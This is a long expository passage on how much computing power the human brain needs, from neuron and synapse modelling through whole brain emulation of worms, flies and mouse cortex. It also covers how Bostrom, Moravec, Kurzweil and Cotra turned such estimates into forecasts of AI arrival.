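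A network with seven layers and 128 channels in each layer explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It scored 0.991 at telling the milliseconds with a spike from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2021 paper gives the depth needed to match the neuron as five to eight layers.

When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. Most receptors let current through whenever transmitter binds to them. An NMDA receptor does so only if the membrane around it is already partly excited, and it stays open for longer. An input therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses have recently been active, and a network imitating the intact neuron apparently needs extra layers to capture these interactions.

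Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network would cost for a whole brain. In each millisecond, the first layer applies a separate weight to each of 1,278 inputs, at each of 35 points in time, for each of 128 channels:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications

The other six layers need 3.4 million more. He rounded the total up to 10 million, each with an addition to go with it, which makes 2 × 10^7 FLOP per millisecond and 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplied by 10^11 neurons, the result is

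2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is 20,000 times the top of his range, and he regards it as interesting evidence for very high estimates. But it is probably too high for several reasons.

The trained network may be much larger than the smallest one that would work. Beniaguev and his colleagues call their measure an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller networks. Their seven-layer network was already a large simplification, since it ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it imitated. They also trained it to predict the exact voltage and the exact time of each spike. If the brain relies mainly on firing rates, a much rougher imitation might be enough.

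Scaling up from one neuron to the whole brain also inflates the estimate. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses, whereas the cell in the study was large. Counting only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex gives 2 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If each input fired once a second, almost all of the first layer's multiplications would be by zero. Skipping them would lower the original total only to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because the other six layers would still have to run.

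The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt the figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, so it would have to get the equivalent of ten FLOP from each molecule. Paul Christiano, another adviser on the project, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit the whole brain to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

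Carlsmith also points out that something that takes a large network to predict cannot necessarily do what the network does. A hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task that their network could learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Even a much simpler ability was in question at the time. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, wrote that it was unclear how far a real neuron, with all its branches, could learn as the simplest artificial neuron does.

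The figure of 2 × 10^21 could also be too low. The detailed model may leave out things that matter in a real cell, it does not learn, and it represents a rat's neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes the same kind of test on neurons from layers 2 and 3 of human and rat cortex. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron. The article attributes this to the human cells' larger and more complex dendrites and to the steeper response of their NMDA receptors. A figure based on human cells could therefore be higher, though the comparison does not show by how much.

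If the seven-layer network were necessary, the brain would require about four orders of magnitude more computing power than the top of Carlsmith's range and eight more than the bottom. He considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing it takes to work out when neurons fire. No other gap in understanding has produced a worked example with so high an estimate.

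### Noisy and changeable synapses

Bostrom's 1998 estimate allowed five bits per signal and did not account for how often synapses fail to transmit. When a spike arrives, the probability that a synapse releases transmitter can range from below 10% at one synapse to above 90% at another. The failures may save energy, because a more reliable synapse needs more release sites. They may also help the brain in some other way, as random variation helps certain computer programs.

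A program can reproduce the failures with a few operations per arriving spike, by picking a random number and comparing it with the synapse's probability of release. Most network models leave the failures out. The computation needed would rise substantially only if the brain controlled these probabilities in some elaborate way, and the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that whether it does is an open question.

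Researchers have also tried to measure how precisely a synapse stores its strength. Bartol and colleagues (2015) examined pairs of synapses that connected the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets size. The differences were small enough to allow 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. But Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) cite evidence that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths, and the lowest published estimate that Carlsmith lists is a quarter of a bit.

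The exact number of bits per synapse matters more for memory than for the number of operations, since one low-precision operation is enough for any of these estimates. At a quarter of a bit each, 10^14 synapses store about 3 terabytes, while 10^15 synapses at five bits each store about 600 terabytes.

A machine may not need the right strength for every synapse. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties gave nearly the same rhythm.

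Synapses also change from moment to moment. A synapse that has just released transmitter may have less available for the next spike, while calcium remaining from the last spike can make it release more. These effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. A program can record when the last spike arrived and calculate how far the synapse has recovered when the next one arrives. This should take far fewer than the 100 operations per spike that Carlsmith allows at the top of his range.

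Together, failures, precision and short-term changes therefore seem unlikely to raise the estimate by more than a factor of ten to a hundred. The estimate could rise much more if the chemistry inside a synapse does something between spikes that a program has to follow continuously. Updating every synapse each millisecond multiplies the basic computing requirement by a thousand to ten thousand, as the earlier count of spikes and time-steps showed.

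### How the brain learns

In 1996 the standard account of learning in the brain was Hebbian, based on which neurons are active together. Researchers had known since 1973 that bursts of stimulation lasting several seconds could strengthen synapses for a long time, but this revealed little about which spikes the synapses responded to.

Henry Markram and colleagues reported in 1997 that a synapse became stronger if the receiving neuron fired about ten milliseconds after a signal arrived, and weaker if it fired ten milliseconds before. This makes sense if the process serves to strengthen inputs that helped to cause a spike. Neuroscientists call it spike-timing-dependent plasticity and can produce it reliably in a dish, but Jan Schulz argued in 2010 that there was little direct evidence for it in living brains.

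The rule adds little computation, because a program only has to compare the times of two spikes. But those times must be accurate to within a few milliseconds, so a program that learned this way could not use firing rates alone, even if rates were enough for everything else.

A rule for one synapse does not explain how a whole brain learns, because it leaves open Waltz's problem of how the brain identifies which of its trillions of synapses were responsible for a mistake. Engineers solve this problem in artificial networks with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection using the strengths of all the connections between it and the network's output. The brain has no obvious way to get this information to each synapse.

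Trained networks develop some of the same responses as brains. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019) mentions resemblances to cells in the visual system and to grid cells, which help animals find their way. The review presents these resemblances as a hint that the brain may use similar algorithms, but calls it an open question how the brain could implement backpropagation. One proposal involves dendrites. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) simulated neurons that receive sensory signals in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another. Keeping the two separate allowed neurons in different layers to coordinate their changes, and the network learned to sort images better than one with a single layer. The simulation shows that such a scheme can work, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses it.

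Carlsmith collected rough costs for several learning rules, mostly from the experts he spoke to.

| Rule | How it changes a connection | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | Responds to activity on both sides, sometimes with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| Node perturbation | Keeps random changes that brought a reward | Less than twice a network that does not learn |
| Backpropagation | Follows the connection's contribution to the error | About twice a network that does not learn |
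| Benna and Fusi (2016) | Lets several linked variables in each synapse change at different speeds | 2 to 30 times a model with one variable per synapse |
| Second-order methods | Also considers how that contribution is itself changing | Rises steeply with the size of the network |

Under the simpler rules, a synapse that changes easily soon loses old memories, and one that changes slowly has trouble forming new ones. In Benna and Fusi's model, each synapse has variables that work at different speeds, so it can form new memories and still keep old ones. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gave artificial learners synapses of this type and found that the learners forgot less of what they had learned earlier. They added 30 variables per synapse, but their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Second-order methods would take much more computation, but Carlsmith had not heard anybody argue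 that the brain uses them.

Simulating the growth of new connections would take very little computing power because the growth is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small projections on which many synapses sit disappear and form again over two weeks. If 4% of 10^15 human synapses were replaced in the same period, the brain would make about 3 × 10^7 replacements per second. Even at 100,000 operations each, simulating them would take only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

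His allowance for learning, up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, covers every rule in the table except the second-order methods. It implies that learning adds about two orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Learning could require more computation if it has to update synapses between spikes. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested a more unusual possibility, that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. The brain may also use a rule that nobody has thought of, since no existing rule explains how people learn many things from far fewer examples than artificial networks need.

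### Glia and chemical signals

In 1996 most neuroscientists regarded glia as support for neurons. Later counts found far fewer glia than they had assumed, but the evidence that glia take part in computing has grown. Mu and colleagues (2019) studied zebrafish whose attempts to swim no longer had any effect. Glia called astrocytes tracked the failed attempts as they accumulated and eventually caused the fish to change their behaviour. Researchers used to think that astrocytes took seconds to respond to neurons, but in 2018 Stobart and colleagues measured responses after about 120 milliseconds. Other experiments have shown that an astrocyte can detect activity at a single synapse.

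This makes it hard to maintain that glia only support neurons, but it does not imply that they compute much. Astrocytes are perhaps 20% to 40% of glia, and many of their responses are slow. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so if glia did most of the brain's computing, they would have to do it on a small fraction of its energy. Kording told Carlsmith that glia might double the computing requirement, but that this hardly mattered because the estimates were probably already wrong by many orders of magnitude.

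Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse. These neuromodulators can alter how whole circuits behave, for example when a sudden noise at night makes a person alert. They include more than a hundred neuropeptides, which Leng and Ludwig (2008) call "public announcements" because they pass from one population of neurons to another. Releasing one packet of peptide may take about 400 spikes. Neurons that produce the hormone oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds.

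If all 10^11 neurons released a packet of neuromodulator every three seconds, there would be about 3 × 10^10 releases per second, compared with at least 10^13 spikes arriving at synapses. Each release would have to take 300 operations to match even the lowest estimate for ordinary signalling. Neuromodulators are therefore important to what the brain does but probably add little to the computing power required. This argument is weaker if their slow effects interact with fast signals in ways that a program must constantly update. Eve Marder warned Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast processes from slow ones partly for convenience.

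Electrical synapses might matter more, although they get less attention. At these junctions, current flows directly from one neuron to another without a neurotransmitter. It flows whether or not either cell fires, so a program may have to update these synapses at every time step. An electrical synapse would need a thousand updates for each update of a chemical one, assuming one-millisecond steps and an average of one spike a second. If one synapse in a hundred were electrical, the electrical synapses would need about ten times as many updates as all the chemical ones. Carlsmith still expects them to add little to the computing power required, mainly because most experts treat their role as minor.

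### What the experts told Carlsmith

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and found no consensus. Anthony Zador thought simple neuron models were probably adequate and doubted that glia did any computing. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of a small worm, thought very simple models were unlikely to succeed and preferred to plan for the worst case.

Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Some experts started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that the models needed more detail, while others started from the complexity of a living cell and asked for evidence that any of it could safely be left out. There was so little evidence either way that an expert's starting point often determined their answer. Several experts admitted that opinions, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, training,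 or wanting their own research to matter.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right program. He sees little strong evidence that the task needs more than 10^17, and gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10^21. He found the reasons to go below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more convincing than those to go above it. He grants that this comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that any smaller amount is too little.

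The possible reasons for a higher figure are correlated, so the chance that at least one of them is right is lower than if they were independent. If synapses turn out to do something too complicated to simplify, dendrites probably do as well, and if one simplification works, others are more likely to.

His probabilities are personal judgements, and he gives several reasons not to rely on them heavily. His training is in philosophy, not neuroscience. He did not try to interview a representative sample, and he suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic to low estimates than their colleagues. Some basic facts, such as the ratio of glia to neurons, turned out to be much less certain than he had expected.

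Better instruments may not be enough to settle the matter. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. They could observe and alter every part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information. Such difficulties make Carlsmith pessimistic about any FLOP/s estimate that relies on what neuroscientists now know.

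## What it costs to simulate a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation is the idea that a computer could copy every detail of the brain, using extra computation to make up for not knowing which details matter.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation mainly needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds to the others from one moment to the next. If thinking depends on a rhythm that thousands of neurons produce together, a correct copy of the neurons will produce that rhythm even if its programmers have never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom add that, in practice, people still need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

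The argument also depends on the brain having, like a pocket calculator, a level of detail below which nothing important happens. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a simulation has to include the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is not feasible if brains are like the fluid at every scale.

### Levels of detail and their dates

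Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. The more detailed levels require far more computing power but less theory, because the behaviour of ions is much better understood than the purpose of a brain region. The table gives the three levels that participants at their 2007 workshop found most plausible. The dates are the earliest years Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million computer to reach each level, based on the trend in supercomputers and the slower trend in ordinary ones.

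| Level | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | The state of each neuron and synapse | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each compartment | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

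The electrophysiology figure assumes 10^15 compartments, 1,000 FLOP per compartment per step, and 10,000 steps per second. For the spiking network, they assumed 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per connection per step, and 1,000 steps per second. The product for the spiking network is 10^19, so the 10^18 in their table seems to be ten times too low. On their supercomputer trend, correcting it would delay the projected date for simulating the network by 3.7 years.

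Frontier became the first computer to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test in May 2022. That was three years after the date in the table, but Frontier cost about $600 million, not $1 million. The price in the table was probably a mistake. On the same trend, a $1 million machine would reach 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but the example Sandberg and Bostrom give is Roadrunner, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. They also say that a $1 billion project could reach each level 11.1 years sooner, which would put 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, when Roadrunner reached 1.7 × 10^15.

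The 2019 forecast was fairly accurate for the fastest supercomputer but far too early for a $1 million machine. If the price of Frontier's performance falls tenfold every 3.7 years, it will reach $1 million in about 2033. At the slower rate of tenfold every 6.4 years, it will reach $1 million in about 2040, close to the more cautious estimate of 2042.

Small animals' brains take much less computing power to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. If computing power were the only obstacle, people should have emulated these brains years ago.

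### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. They had spent 15 years tracing the connections by hand through electron microscope images of several worms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says an ordinary computer now has enough speed and memory to simulate these neurons and their connections.

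Forty years after White's map, no program reproduces everything the worm does. Real worms search for food, follow chemical trails, sleep, and learn which smells go with food. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl but cannot follow a trail or learn. In a 2018 version, signals passed from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense the results of its own movements.

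A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback. It represents 136 of the neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and moves in real time, at 30 frames per second. The model reproduces only one behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They estimated the properties of the rest by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms.

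They had to make these adjustments because the wiring map does not give the strength of each connection or the electrical properties of each neuron. It also leaves out the signals that neuropeptides and other chemicals carry outside synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of these chemical signals, activity often spread differently than expected from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides. Individual worms also differ in as many as 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, so a map that combines several animals may not describe any real worm exactly.

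### The fruit fly

In 2024, researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Their model works at the spiking-network level, with simple neurons that add up their inputs but gradually lose the accumulated charge. A single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system of this size.

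The strength of each connection in the model depends on the number of synapses in it and on one constant for the whole brain. To set this constant, the team used the reflex that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. They chose the value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drive a proboscis motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

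This is good evidence that some circuits need very little biological detail. But the team tested the model mainly on two circuits that biologists already understood well. Its neurons stay silent unless stimulated, whereas real ones are always active. The model also has no electrical synapses and no body. As of 2025, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with its normal background activity.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They knew the wiring, but not the strength of individual synapses or how quickly each type of neuron responds. To find usable values, they trained the model to detect movement in film clips. The model then developed responses that biologists had already observed in real flies. For example, some cells responded most strongly to movement in one direction. When the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitatory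 and inhibitory connections, the model performed much worse.

The training worked because the researchers knew that this part of the brain detects movement, and that knowledge made up for measurements they did not have. Emulation is supposed to use measurements to make up for not knowing what a part of the brain does. For most parts of a human brain, researchers would have no such task to train a model on.

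### Rat and mouse cortex

The Swiss Blue Brain Project simulated 36 cubic millimetres of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. A recent version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It works at the electrophysiology level, with many compartments per neuron and detailed models of ion channels and transmitter release.

The project had no wiring diagram for this tissue. Its researchers placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities found in real cortex, put synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, and then removed synapses until their density matched that of real tissue. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only "in the statistical sense". Connections in a real brain may follow rules that can't be inferred from the distance between cells.

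The simulation ran on the project's own supercomputer, Blue Brain 5. Zanichelli and colleagues give its speed as 0.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but a single V100 graphics processor is faster than that, so they probably meant 0.8 × 10^15.

The simulated tissue had background activity similar to a living rat's, and it responded with realistic timing to simulated whisker movements. The researchers recreated five laboratory experiments, but they had used two of them to tune the model, so only the other three were independent tests. They had to approximate signals from the rest of the brain, and an isolated piece of cortex has no behaviour to compare with a rat's. Matching recorded activity is also weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism, because different combinations of synapses and cell properties can produce nearly the same activity, as they do in the crab's stomach circuit.

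In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse. According to the institute's announcement (Dueweke, 2025), the simulation has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron is divided into many compartments, and the program calculates the ion flows and voltage in each compartment.

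The team ran the simulation on Fugaku, which has 158,976 computing units, or nodes, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. By Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer trend, computers would be powerful enough to simulate a mouse brain at the electrophysiology level in 2022, about 11 years before a human brain. The simulation came three years after that date and still ran much slower than real time, although the cortex it modelled has only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons.

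The simulated cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. It was not seeing anything, controlling a body or performing a task. The connections came from databases that combine measurements from many mice, so the model is not a copy of any particular animal. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation "a technical milestone" in a news release quoted by the news site GeekWire. It shows that a supercomputer can run a model this large and detailed, but not that the model works like a mouse's cortex.

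### From a mouse cortex to a human brain

The mouse simulation can be used to estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain in the same detail. Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the title of the team's paper gives the number of neurons as 9 million.

4 × 10^17 × 32 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s to run the mouse cortex in real time

1.3 × 10^19 ÷ 9 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per neuron

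1.4 × 10^12 × 86 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s for a human brain

This is as much computing power as 300,000 Fugakus. It is 12 times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for the electrophysiology level, and about a million times the top of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's performance.

The calculation assumes that the simulation used Fugaku's full processing speed, which is unlikely. It gives 14 times as much computing per neuron as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^11 FLOP/s, which is enough for 10,000 compartments. Fugaku's processors probably spent much of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. If Fugaku's processors were often waiting, simulating a human brain would take less than 10^23 FLOP/s of arithmetic, but a machine built like Fugaku might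 still need to be rated at 10^23 FLOP/s to run the simulation in real time.

It also assumes that an average human neuron takes as much computation as one in a mouse's cortex. Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum and should take less, while those in the human cortex are larger and may take more. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Scaling by the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses instead gives 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Both methods assume that computation grows in proportion to the size of the model, although a larger computer also has to send more data over longer distances.

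Simulations with simpler neurons have already reached human size. The table compares two of them with the mouse cortex.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Computer | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments per neuron | Fugaku | 32 |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | One compartment per neuron | K computer | 578 |
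| Whole human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One compartment per neuron | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |

The K computer could perform 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The same calculation gives about 10^8 FLOP/s for each neuron in the cerebellum simulation, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 in the mouse cortex simulation. Greater detail therefore increased the computing power needed per neuron about 15,000-fold, close to the factor of 10,000 between Sandberg and Bostrom's first two levels. Part of the increase arose because the mouse neurons had about 2,900 synapses each and the cerebellum neurons only 80.

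The cerebellum model reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The whole-brain model, by Lu and colleagues, has as many neurons as a human brain but fewer than half as many synapses as the lowest usual estimate. They estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, which are far too large to show individual neurons. They then adjusted the model to match brain scans of people looking at images, after which its activity in the cortex correlated with the scans at 0.75. They had enough computing power to run 86 billion simple neurons slowly, but no way to find out how the neurons in a real brain connect.

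### What a copy would need besides computing power

The largest piece of human brain in which researchers have mapped synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but people had checked and corrected only 104 when the map was published. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, tracing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

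A complete wiring diagram would still not specify how each neuron responds to its inputs. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, criticized their study on this point in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said that it dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure and did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does. A later forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, also separates recording the structure from working out what the components do, and compares scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial neural network. The weights are enough to copy an artificial network because engineers already know how its units work, but nobody has an equivalent description of the brain's neurons.

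One way to learn how a worm's neurons affect each other is to stimulate some and record how others respond. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, and expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments. Another way is to train a program on recordings of normal activity. Simeon and colleagues (2024) did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes ahead.

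Neither approach is practical for a whole human brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so even in mice, researchers can record at most about a million of the 70 million neurons at once, and too slowly to catch individual spikes. In people, they have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time with a single probe. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest starting with worms, young fish and flies, where researchers can study both structure and activity in detail. The aim is to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then apply this to larger brains that nobody can record in full.

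Work on small animals could also help establish how much computing power a human emulation needs. If simple neurons are enough to reproduce everything a worm or a fly does, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s becomes more plausible for humans. If a copy works only when it includes the chemistry inside each cell, the requirement may be closer to 10^25 FLOP/s.

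## Turning a compute estimate into a date

Bostrom's 1998 paper is a good example of turning an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, because he stated all his inputs and later checked them several times.

### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom compared the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, with two targets, Moravec's 10^14 and his own 10^17. He assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. To reach the lower target, computers had to become 67 times as fast. Six doublings multiply speed by 64, so this takes about six years at the faster rate and nine at the slower. The higher target requires a factor of 67,000, or about sixteen doublings.

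| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Years Bostrom gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | |

His dates for the higher target are one to two years later than the round figure of 10^17 implies. They fit the unrounded product of his inputs, 2.5 × 10^17, so he probably used that.

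Computers reached both targets about when Bostrom expected. IBM's Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and by 2020 Fugaku could perform 4 × 10^17. His forecast was more accurate than he had reason to expect, since he thought Moore's law, the rule that computer speed keeps doubling, had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Part of the growth came from bigger budgets. The US government was paying $94 million for a leading machine when he wrote, and a later one, Frontier, cost about $600 million. In 2000 he added that forecasters should ask how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, can buy.

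No human-level machine appeared between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom had not predicted one. He expected AI researchers to wait up to ten years longer for computers of that speed, and he guessed that the neuroscience would take fifteen years, until about 2012. In 2008 he explained that he had been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he personally gave it a probability below 50%.

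### Dates for cheap computers

Other forecasters cared more about when an ordinary person could afford such a machine. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected computers performing 10^13 operations per second to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Ten years later he had raised the requirement to 10^14 and expected a $1,000 machine of that speed in the 2020s. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kurzweil put the requirement at 2 × 10^16 and expected a $1,000 computer to meet it in 2023. He also expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much computing power as a human brain by 2049, which would require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months for 26 years.

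Moravec's 1988 forecast for cheap hardware came true ten years early. In 2020, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s at the price of a V100 graphics processor, not counting the rest of the computer. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2,000 times as much by 2023. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 18 months from 2020, it would reach his figure in about 2036.

Some people went straight from hardware to a date for the AI itself. In 1999, aged nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself past human intelligence. He had also sprayed "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt, though he says this was more of a goal than a forecast. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030. His range was more sensible than a single year, because the date depended on software as well as hardware.

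At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same pace for decades after computers matched people. Machines that thought thousands of times faster than human engineers would presumably design better chips much sooner. Kurzweil answered that faster research by machines was what would keep the trend going. Economists might say he could be right if chips get harder to improve at just the rate that offsets the faster research, but nothing in his graphs showed that they would.

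### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec is the first example in Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, a series of arguments with imaginary opponents. Yudkowsky portrays him as predicting human-level AI in about 2010, the year he expected supercomputers to be fast enough, and if Moravec did make that forecast, it was wrong.

Several readers disputed this in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Paul Christiano quoted Moravec's two hardware dates and read the book as predicting a transformation "between 2010 and 2030", with a wide margin of error. Another reader cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, and claimed it referred to intelligent machines as well as hardware. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and found predictions that a personal computer would have human-equivalent power within 40 years and that machines would surpass people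 in every important way within 50.

On any of the later readings, the forecast is still unresolved in 2026, so it can't serve as a clear example of a biological estimate that failed. Yudkowsky's case does not depend on the forecast failing, however. He objects to how Moravec got from the hardware to a date, and that reasoning could be bad even if the date turned out to be right by luck.

The imaginary Moravec in the essay defends himself by saying that his estimate of the brain's computing power could hardly be off by more than a factor of a thousand, which is only ten years of Moore's law. But he also assumed that someone would know how to program the machine soon after it became available.

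### From running a brain to training one

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra therefore asked when somebody could afford to *train* transformative AI, her term for a system powerful enough to transform the economy.

Moravec has some excuse for leaving training out. As Yudkowsky points out, a chess programmer in 1988 wrote a search program, perhaps adjusted how it valued knights and bishops, and ran it. At the time, neural networks with more than a few layers could not learn properly, and hardly anyone expected a separate training phase to use millions of times as much computation as a single run.

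Nobody knew how much training a transformative system would need, so Cotra took guesses from biology, which she called biological anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years comes to about 10^24 FLOP.
- The neural network anchors start from a network about as powerful as a brain and estimate what it would take to train one with current methods. There are several, depending on how long the tasks are.
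- The genome anchor is similar, but sets the size of the network by the amount of information in the human genome.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in the history that led to humans.

The brain estimates from earlier sections enter most directly into the first two. For a neural network, the calculation is roughly

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

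Yudkowsky gives Cotra's inputs as 10^16 FLOP/s and 10^13 examples. She drew on a report by Carlsmith, who thought 10^15 FLOP/s, a tenth of her figure, was probably enough. If the network can learn something from each second of work, training takes 10^16 FLOP/s × 1 second × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. If it has to work for a day before anybody can tell how well it did, training takes about 10^34 FLOP, and if it has to work for a year, 3 × 10^36. Training the language model GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

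The time per example can therefore matter more than the brain estimate. Carlsmith's range for running compute covers four orders of magnitude, while going from a second to a year per example covers seven and a half. A tenfold error in running compute still changes the result at least tenfold, and somewhat more if a bigger network also needs more examples.

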